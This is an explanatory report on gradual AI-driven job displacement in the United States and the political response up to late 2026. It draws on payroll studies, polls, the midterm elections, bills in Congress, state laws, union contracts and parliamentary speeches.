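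The estimate is large enough to call for caution. The Democratic share fell by about 3 points nationally between the two elections, so if the estimate is right, a tiny difference in job advertisements had as large an effect as the entire national swing. A gain of 3.4 points in vote share would also normally change the margin between two parties by almost 7 points, but the study reports an average change in the margin of only about 0.5. Although the researchers adjusted for many local differences, AI hiring may partly reflect something else, such as the growth of suburbs that were already moving towards the Democrats.

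The study also measures local demand for AI skills, not local job losses from AI, so it does not contradict the research on robots, which measured a technology that had already reduced employment. A county could gain AI engineers while its young accountants failed to find work, and the voters who benefited would be easier to see in the results than the applicants nobody hired. Antoniades and colleagues accept that the pattern may change as firms use AI more widely.

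The Democrats held the presidency in 2024, so the study cannot fully separate support for the left from support for the incumbent party. AI hiring should help the Republicans in 2028 if voters were rewarding a good local economy, but it should still help the Democrats if the main cause was the arrival of graduates.

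## AI job losses and the political response in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, national figures showed no mass displacement of American workers by AI. Unemployment was 4 percent in November, down from 4.6 percent a year earlier. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026). They cut 6,000 jobs in November, but layoffs were still historically low.

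These totals could hide gradual displacement. Baby boomers are retiring and the Trump administration has restricted immigration, so some economists think unemployment could hold steady with almost no new jobs. AI has also created jobs building data centres, the large computing facilities it runs on. Partly for this reason, factories added 101,000 jobs in 2026 and construction firms added 95,000. In the national count, an electrician newly hired at a data centre offsets a graduate who can't find work at an accounting firm.

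### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations was therefore lower by

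1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 percent

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent in the whole sample.

By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It grew by about 5.6 percentage points a year before then and by about 4.4 points a year afterwards. There is no sign that the process is speeding up, but the percentages are rounded, so they don't establish that it has slowed.

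The gap widened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, so it is a case of gradual displacement if AI is the cause. Employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed, so the decline has not shown up in the wages of people who already hold these jobs.

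### Whether AI is the cause

Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors published their first results in August 2025. One rival explanation is that technology and finance firms, which employ many people in exposed occupations, cut hiring because borrowing became expensive after interest rates rose steeply in 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and that exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They also note that the gap is larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national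 surveys. In a summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they add that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. They present all their figures as descriptions, not as estimates of what AI caused.

The education result may mean that graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. It may also mean that AI is replacing the textbook knowledge new graduates bring to a job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

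The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so any decline that began before then must have had another cause at first. The political scientist Andrew Hall, who wrote the essay on jobless prosperity in Free Systems, points out that unemployment among recent American graduates overtook the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

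Some studies find no effect. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average change in earnings or hours of more than about 2 percent. But this result mostly covers people who already had jobs, and the American evidence suggests that they are not the ones who lose out. According to Brookings, several of the best-known American studies compare employment trends with AI exposure or use, a method that shows correlation but does not establish the cause.

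Economists with millions of payroll records disagree about why firms are hiring fewer young people, so most rejected applicants have little chance of knowing whether AI is responsible. If it is, a gradual displacement is in its fourth year. A campaign against AI would target the wrong cause if the decline in hiring has another explanation.

### Losses that nobody has to report

American employers with at least 100 staff generally have to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, but they do not have to disclose that they have stopped hiring.

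A small cut in hiring is enough to produce the decline in the payroll data. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people aged 22 to 25, who all started at 22 and stay in their jobs. About 250 of them turn 26 each year, and employers hire 250 new 22-year-olds to replace them. If employers hire only 220 a year, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 30 a year, or about 11 percent over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026. Nobody loses a job, and employers still hire 88 percent as many people as before. If they never make up for the missing hires, the gap should eventually spread to workers in their late twenties.

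The Swedish payments company Klarna largely stopped hiring in 2023. Its staff shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because people who left were not replaced. Its chief executive credited AI. In 2025 he said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of customer service, and the company began hiring people for that work again.

The reasons employers give for layoffs are unreliable. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted about 1.2 million announced job cuts in the United States in 2025, and employers cited AI for about 55,000 of them. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway if they want to impress investors, or call the cuts a reorganisation if they fear bad publicity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce.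 When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, he said the reason was the company's culture, not AI. In March 2025 New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notice form, and no employer answered yes in the first few months.

### AI that improves at everything at once

In April 2026, MIT researchers published a study, revised in July, of whether AI itself improves gradually or suddenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two possibilities. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from almost always failing at a narrow group of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets steadily better at nearly all tasks.

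Researchers took 6,648 tasks that involve text from an official US list of what people do in each occupation, wrote examples of them, and had 41 AI models complete the examples. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without changes, and 60 percent of answers passed.

To distinguish a wave from a tide, Mertens and colleagues measured how much AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a slightly better model can suddenly do many tasks that were just too long for the previous one. They found that the share of acceptable answers fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. Newer models were also better by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 percent in the second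 quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

If this trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks acceptably 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this a fast scenario because progress may slow. The result applies only to text-based tasks for which a GPT-4 screening suggested that AI could save at least a tenth of the time. In earlier tests by the research organisation METR, many of them on programming, success rates fell much more steeply as tasks got longer, so AI's progress in software may be more sudden, closer to a crashing wave.

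Steady progress on tasks can still lead to a sudden change in whole jobs. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and AI can replace the worker only if it gets all ten right. If its success on each task is independent of the others, its chances of getting all ten right are as follows.

| Success at each task | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 88% | 28% |
| 97% | 74% |

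The first ten-point improvement barely affects the worker, but the improvement from 88 to 97 percent could put them out of work. In practice one person might check the work of several AI systems, which would spread the losses over a longer period. In the model by Imas and colleagues, steady technical improvement also leads to sudden job losses.

Mertens and colleagues say the rising tide has both an advantage and a drawback for policymakers. Because progress is predictable, governments still have time to build institutions to handle displacement. But if AI improves across most text-based work, displaced workers will have fewer safe occupations to move into. A translator who retrains as a paralegal, for example, may be displaced again.

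A rising tide may also make it harder to divide workers. In the sequencing models, each group votes against the one before it because it feels safe itself. When AI gets better at translation, accounting and legal research in the same year, few workers in those fields have reason to feel safe, and a majority may want insurance. The order in which firms adopt AI could still divide them.

### Concern and priority

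In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, nearly 80 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

Voters rank AI low when they have to choose between issues. AI was not among the 20 most important issues in the polling that Free Systems reviewed in May 2026, although it was rising faster than any other issue. When Fox News asked voters in April to name their most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent named AI.

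The two kinds of poll are consistent, because someone can consider it very important to protect workers from AI and still worry more about the rent. The gap resembles the one in the petition experiment, where far more people wanted politicians to act than signed a petition. But questions about the most important issue probably understate concern about AI and jobs, because a parent whose child can't find a first job may answer "the economy".

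Voters in the November 2026 midterms named the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News exit polls (2026). The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters, found the same two issues at the top (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

AI mattered in the 2026 midterms, mostly because of data centres. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped shape key races as the Democrats won control of Congress, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own community, and more than half called the issue a major factor in their vote. Most local ballot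 measures against data centres passed, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

A data centre is an easy target for a political campaign because it has an address, an owner and neighbours who know one another, and a local council can refuse permission. A job that is never advertised has none of these features. This supports the pessimists' view that politics responds to visible events. But data centres also spread over several years, so visibility and concentration explain the response better than pace does. Many opponents may not have been thinking about AI at all. Hall cites the writer Matthew Yglesias, who sees much of the opposition as ordinary resistance to building near people's homes.

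Restrictions on data centres could slow displacement by making computing power scarcer, but they would also eliminate some of the construction and factory jobs that the AI boom has created. As with the tariffs of 2018, voters would have acted against something they already disliked, with uncertain effects on their jobs.

About 7 in 10 voters under 30 supported a Democrat for the House of Representatives in the midterms, after splitting almost evenly in the 2024 presidential election. This age group includes the people employers have stopped hiring for jobs exposed to AI, but the poll provides no evidence that AI was the reason for the shift, and most of these voters said they were voting to oppose Trump. Only about 1 in 10 midterm voters were under 30, so the people hurt most by reduced hiring would have limited influence even if they all voted the same way.

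### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress did not wait for mass layoffs. CBS News describes four bills that respond to the possibility of displacement.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | 2025, House version in July 2026 | Senators Mark Warner (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs, and the Department of Labor publishes the data |
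| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | August 2026 | Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats | A tax on AI companies pays for new jobs |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Senator Mark Kelly (Democrat) | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits can pay for retraining |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Senator Ron Wyden (Democrat) | Longer unemployment benefits when unemployment is high, and retraining |

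All four were still proposals in October. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. The Democratic sponsors could then reintroduce theirs in a Congress their party controls, but Trump could veto them.

Only the Warner and Hawley bill had support from both parties in the Senate. It would create a public record of job losses, which employers can now describe however they like. But a count of layoffs alone would miss most of the decline in the ADP data. Capturing that decline would also require employers to report the positions they decided not to fill, and even then the count would leave out jobs that a growing firm would have created without AI.

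Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent. Because this threshold is a fixed level, a slow rise would eventually trigger the extension, even if it never triggered the Sahm rule. But in the earlier example, where unemployment rises from 4 percent by 0.36 points a year, reaching the threshold would take 12.5 years. The extension also would not help people who have never had a job.

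Casar's bill would tax AI companies on the number of tokens (word fragments) their systems process, at a rate that rises with unemployment. This would make AI more expensive when many people were out of work, so the bill could slow displacement as well as pay for its effects. Kelly's proposal would tax excess profits at 50 percent. In May, Hall wrote that no state or federal bill combined an expectation of vast displacement with populist measures. Kelly's and Casar's proposals come much closer to that description, and they appeared while unemployment was falling.

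### State laws and union contracts

State legislators have mostly dealt with how employers use AI to manage people who still have jobs. Hall collected the AI bills that states considered over three years and found that most of the labour bills would limit electronic monitoring or automated hiring and firing decisions. Democrats concentrated on these limits, while Republicans focused on collecting data and planning for workforce changes.

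Some of these proposals have become law. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers when they use AI in hiring or dismissals, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Neither measure would prevent an employer from replacing a worker with AI or leaving a post unfilled.

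A few laws reserve work for people. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy and required its community colleges to use human instructors. Legislators justified these laws as protection for patients and students, and each covers only one occupation, so they are far from a coordinated political response.

Unions have negotiated stronger protection for their members. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a rule that studios cannot count AI as a writer. That year, hotel workers in Las Vegas won advance notice of new technology and severance pay if it eliminates their jobs. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and ratified a contract in February 2025 that bars fully automated terminals until 2030.

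Like the West Coast longshoremen in 1960, these workers bargained before most of the displacement they feared had happened, and they could all shut down their employers' business, which most office workers cannot do. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and a contract rarely covers people the employer has not yet hired.

### What parliaments talk about

*Meeting the Coming Wave*, by the political scientists Chueri and Törnberg, examines about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the speeches about AI and work and to classify what each speaker feared, hoped for and proposed. In a check of 538 speeches, the model's judgment of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's almost 98 percent of the time.

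Politicians began to discuss the subject early. Speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of the total, and the share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Together, these changes roughly tripled the attention to AI and work:

0.0106 × 0.180 ≈ 0.19 percent of speeches in 2023

0.0170 × 0.338 ≈ 0.57 percent in early 2026

The claim that slow job losses escape political attention would be false if it meant that politicians ignore displacement until it is large. But about 99.4 percent of speeches in early 2026 were still on other subjects, and most of the responses politicians proposed would not protect workers.

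| Response | Share of proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage adoption and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% | Safeguards, rights for workers, limits on use |
| Train people | 20.6% | Retraining, AI education |
| Compensate losses | 2.3% | Income support, shorter working hours |

About 125 speeches, roughly one in 12,000, proposed compensation. The largest group of regulatory proposals concerned copyright and the creative industries. The most common early response to AI was to encourage firms to adopt it, which could speed up displacement.

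Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI is a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat to work. Radical-right parties talked about AI much as conservatives and liberals did, and more than 80 percent of their speeches that took a clear view described it as an opportunity. Voters in regions with many robots have tended to move towards the radical right, so people who lose work to AI may support parties that want more of it. Governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, perhaps because they expect voters to hold them responsible for economic growth.

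The study examined speeches rather than laws, and a government can act without much debate. It also ended before most of the bills in the American Congress appeared. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation may be rare because people who have lost work to AI do not yet form a large and stable group. If so, visible displacement could change the debate by creating such a group, though a decline in hiring might never do so.

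### Waiting for unemployment to rise

Hall, writing in Free Systems, expects no real backlash until unemployment has risen by about two percentage points and the public blames AI. By backlash he means demands for specific, punitive policies, rather than just a poor opinion of the technology. He bases the figure on estimates that the governing party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Two points of the vote would have been enough to change the result of the 2024 presidential election.

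His theory does not require most voters to lose their jobs. He cites research in which people judge the economy by what happens to their neighbours and others like them, so parents may react when their grown children cannot find a first job. This is the most plausible way for a hiring freeze to influence voters it does not directly affect. It also makes a fixed unemployment threshold less convincing, because parents can notice this while the national rate hardly moves.

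Reduced hiring of young people could continue for years without raising unemployment by two points. Suppose that 8 percent of the workforce is aged 22 to 25 and two-fifths of this group would normally work in exposed occupations. They make up 3.2 percent of all workers. With a gap of 19 percent, even if every missing worker were unemployed, the national rate would rise by only

0.032 × 0.19 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

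The gap would have to exceed 60 percent for unemployment to rise by two points. If the gap grows by about 5 points a year, that would take more than eight more years. The actual effect on unemployment is smaller, because many of the missing workers have found other jobs or stopped looking.

In a survey that Hall describes, economists expect unemployment of only about 6 percent in 2030 and 2050 even if AI improves rapidly, but they expect a larger fall in the share of adults who work or look for work. Unemployment would then rise by barely two points, and much of the displacement would appear as people leaving the labour force. If Hall is right about the threshold, the large loss of work that the economists forecast might not provoke a backlash.

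Hall also doubts that a crisis during an AI boom would resemble the Depression. He argues that the New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite had suffered along with farmers and the unemployed. If output and profits rise while people lose work, the owners of AI companies have much less reason to compromise. He sees the closest parallel in the Industrial Revolution, and the adjustment to that took most of a century.

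### A phase that looks normal

Leicht expects AI to displace workers in two phases. In the first, which looks ordinary, some people lose work, but lower prices increase demand and other occupations grow. The second begins when AI agents can do all the work in a field without people, and in so many fields that displaced workers have few places left to go. He guesses that the phases will be perhaps five years apart.

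The figures for 2026 fit this first phase well. Unemployment has fallen, experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI are doing fine, and AI has created jobs on building sites. But the figures would look the same if AI never caused large-scale displacement, so they cannot confirm that a second phase is coming. Leicht accepts this and wants experts to agree in advance on what evidence would show that the second phase has begun.

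The danger to credibility that Leicht describes may already be visible. In 2025, Dario Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent in as little as one year. That year has passed, with unemployment at 4 percent. His forecast still has several years to run, but people who heard only the alarming number may already have concluded that he was wrong. Leicht advises those who expect a second phase to say from the start that the first will look ordinary.

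He also disagrees with people who dismiss retraining and wage insurance as too small for what is coming. He argues that these measures would help workers in the first phase and could keep politics calm enough for a serious debate about the second. Scholars of creeping crises would worry more that such measures convince the public that the problem is solved.

### Alarm ahead of the losses

People who think public alarm about AI and jobs already exceeds the actual losses can also reasonably draw a more optimistic conclusion, that a gradual process has not escaped notice. Most people in the 2024 petition study already wanted politicians to act, and senators have since proposed taxes and longer benefits, although economists see no major displacement. According to *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Senator Bernie Sanders released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate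 almost 100 million American jobs within ten years.

But most of this alarm is about an expected collapse rather than the slow loss already visible in payroll data. Wyden's 8.5 percent threshold would help in a deep slump but not at the current unemployment rate of 4 percent. A country could therefore worry a great deal about AI and still overlook gradual displacement because its politicians were preparing for a sudden one. If the collapse doesn't come, the concern may also fade, as it did after the American automation scare of the 1960s.

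The evidence so far counts against the attention link more than the others. People and politicians have noticed that AI might take jobs, but they have organised mainly against data centres. Apart from a few narrow state laws, politicians have not passed measures that would help the young workers whom employers no longer hire.

### Measures that do not depend on alarm

Better data would be useful whichever side is right. Hall thinks AI companies should publish data on how customers use their systems and help to build indicators of displacement. Leicht would also compel them by law and give the government's statistical agencies more resources. Companies have some reason to leave out figures that make them look responsible for job losses, which favours a legal duty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Anthropic's releases since September 2025 have included requests that other companies'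 software sends to the model, which narrows the gap Leicht found in the company's usage data. These researchers have also begun to publish their own indicators every month.

Hall also recommends automatic triggers. A legislature could tie one to youth employment in exposed occupations, measured from a fixed date. If the gap grew evenly from November 2022 to July 2025, a 10 percent trigger would have started retraining grants in about September 2024, when a trigger based on mass unemployment would not have taken effect. The grants would have gone out even if interest rates had caused the gap, but the young people affected needed work either way. Choosing the data is a bigger difficulty, because the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and a threshold that suits one source could be wrong for another.

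AI companies have also made proposals. According to Hall's summary of them, OpenAI's suggestions in an April 2026 paper included a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. In an October 2025 paper, Anthropic discussed taxes on computing power, sovereign wealth funds and "Automation Adjustment Assistance", modelled on the programme for workers who lost jobs to trade. The trade programme is a discouraging model because it reached few of the workers it was meant for, and proving what caused a layoff would be even harder with AI.

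Anthropic's support for larger measures depends on how severe the disruption becomes. Its paper reserves ideas such as sovereign wealth funds for the fastest scenarios, which avoids expensive measures that may prove unnecessary. But slow displacement might never qualify for the larger measures, however many people lost their jobs in total. A tax on computing power, which the paper considers for milder disruption, would make AI more expensive relative to employing people. A high enough tax could slow displacement as well as raise money.

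Hall doubts that any company plan can settle the matter in advance. He argues that lasting social contracts come from conflict between groups with real power, and that the public will see a company's plan as an opening offer. Once large job losses begin, he expects voters to demand much more than these papers propose, including bans on AI in particular industries and a right for workers to refuse automation. Given Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it is also unclear whether workers will still have enough power to bargain by then.
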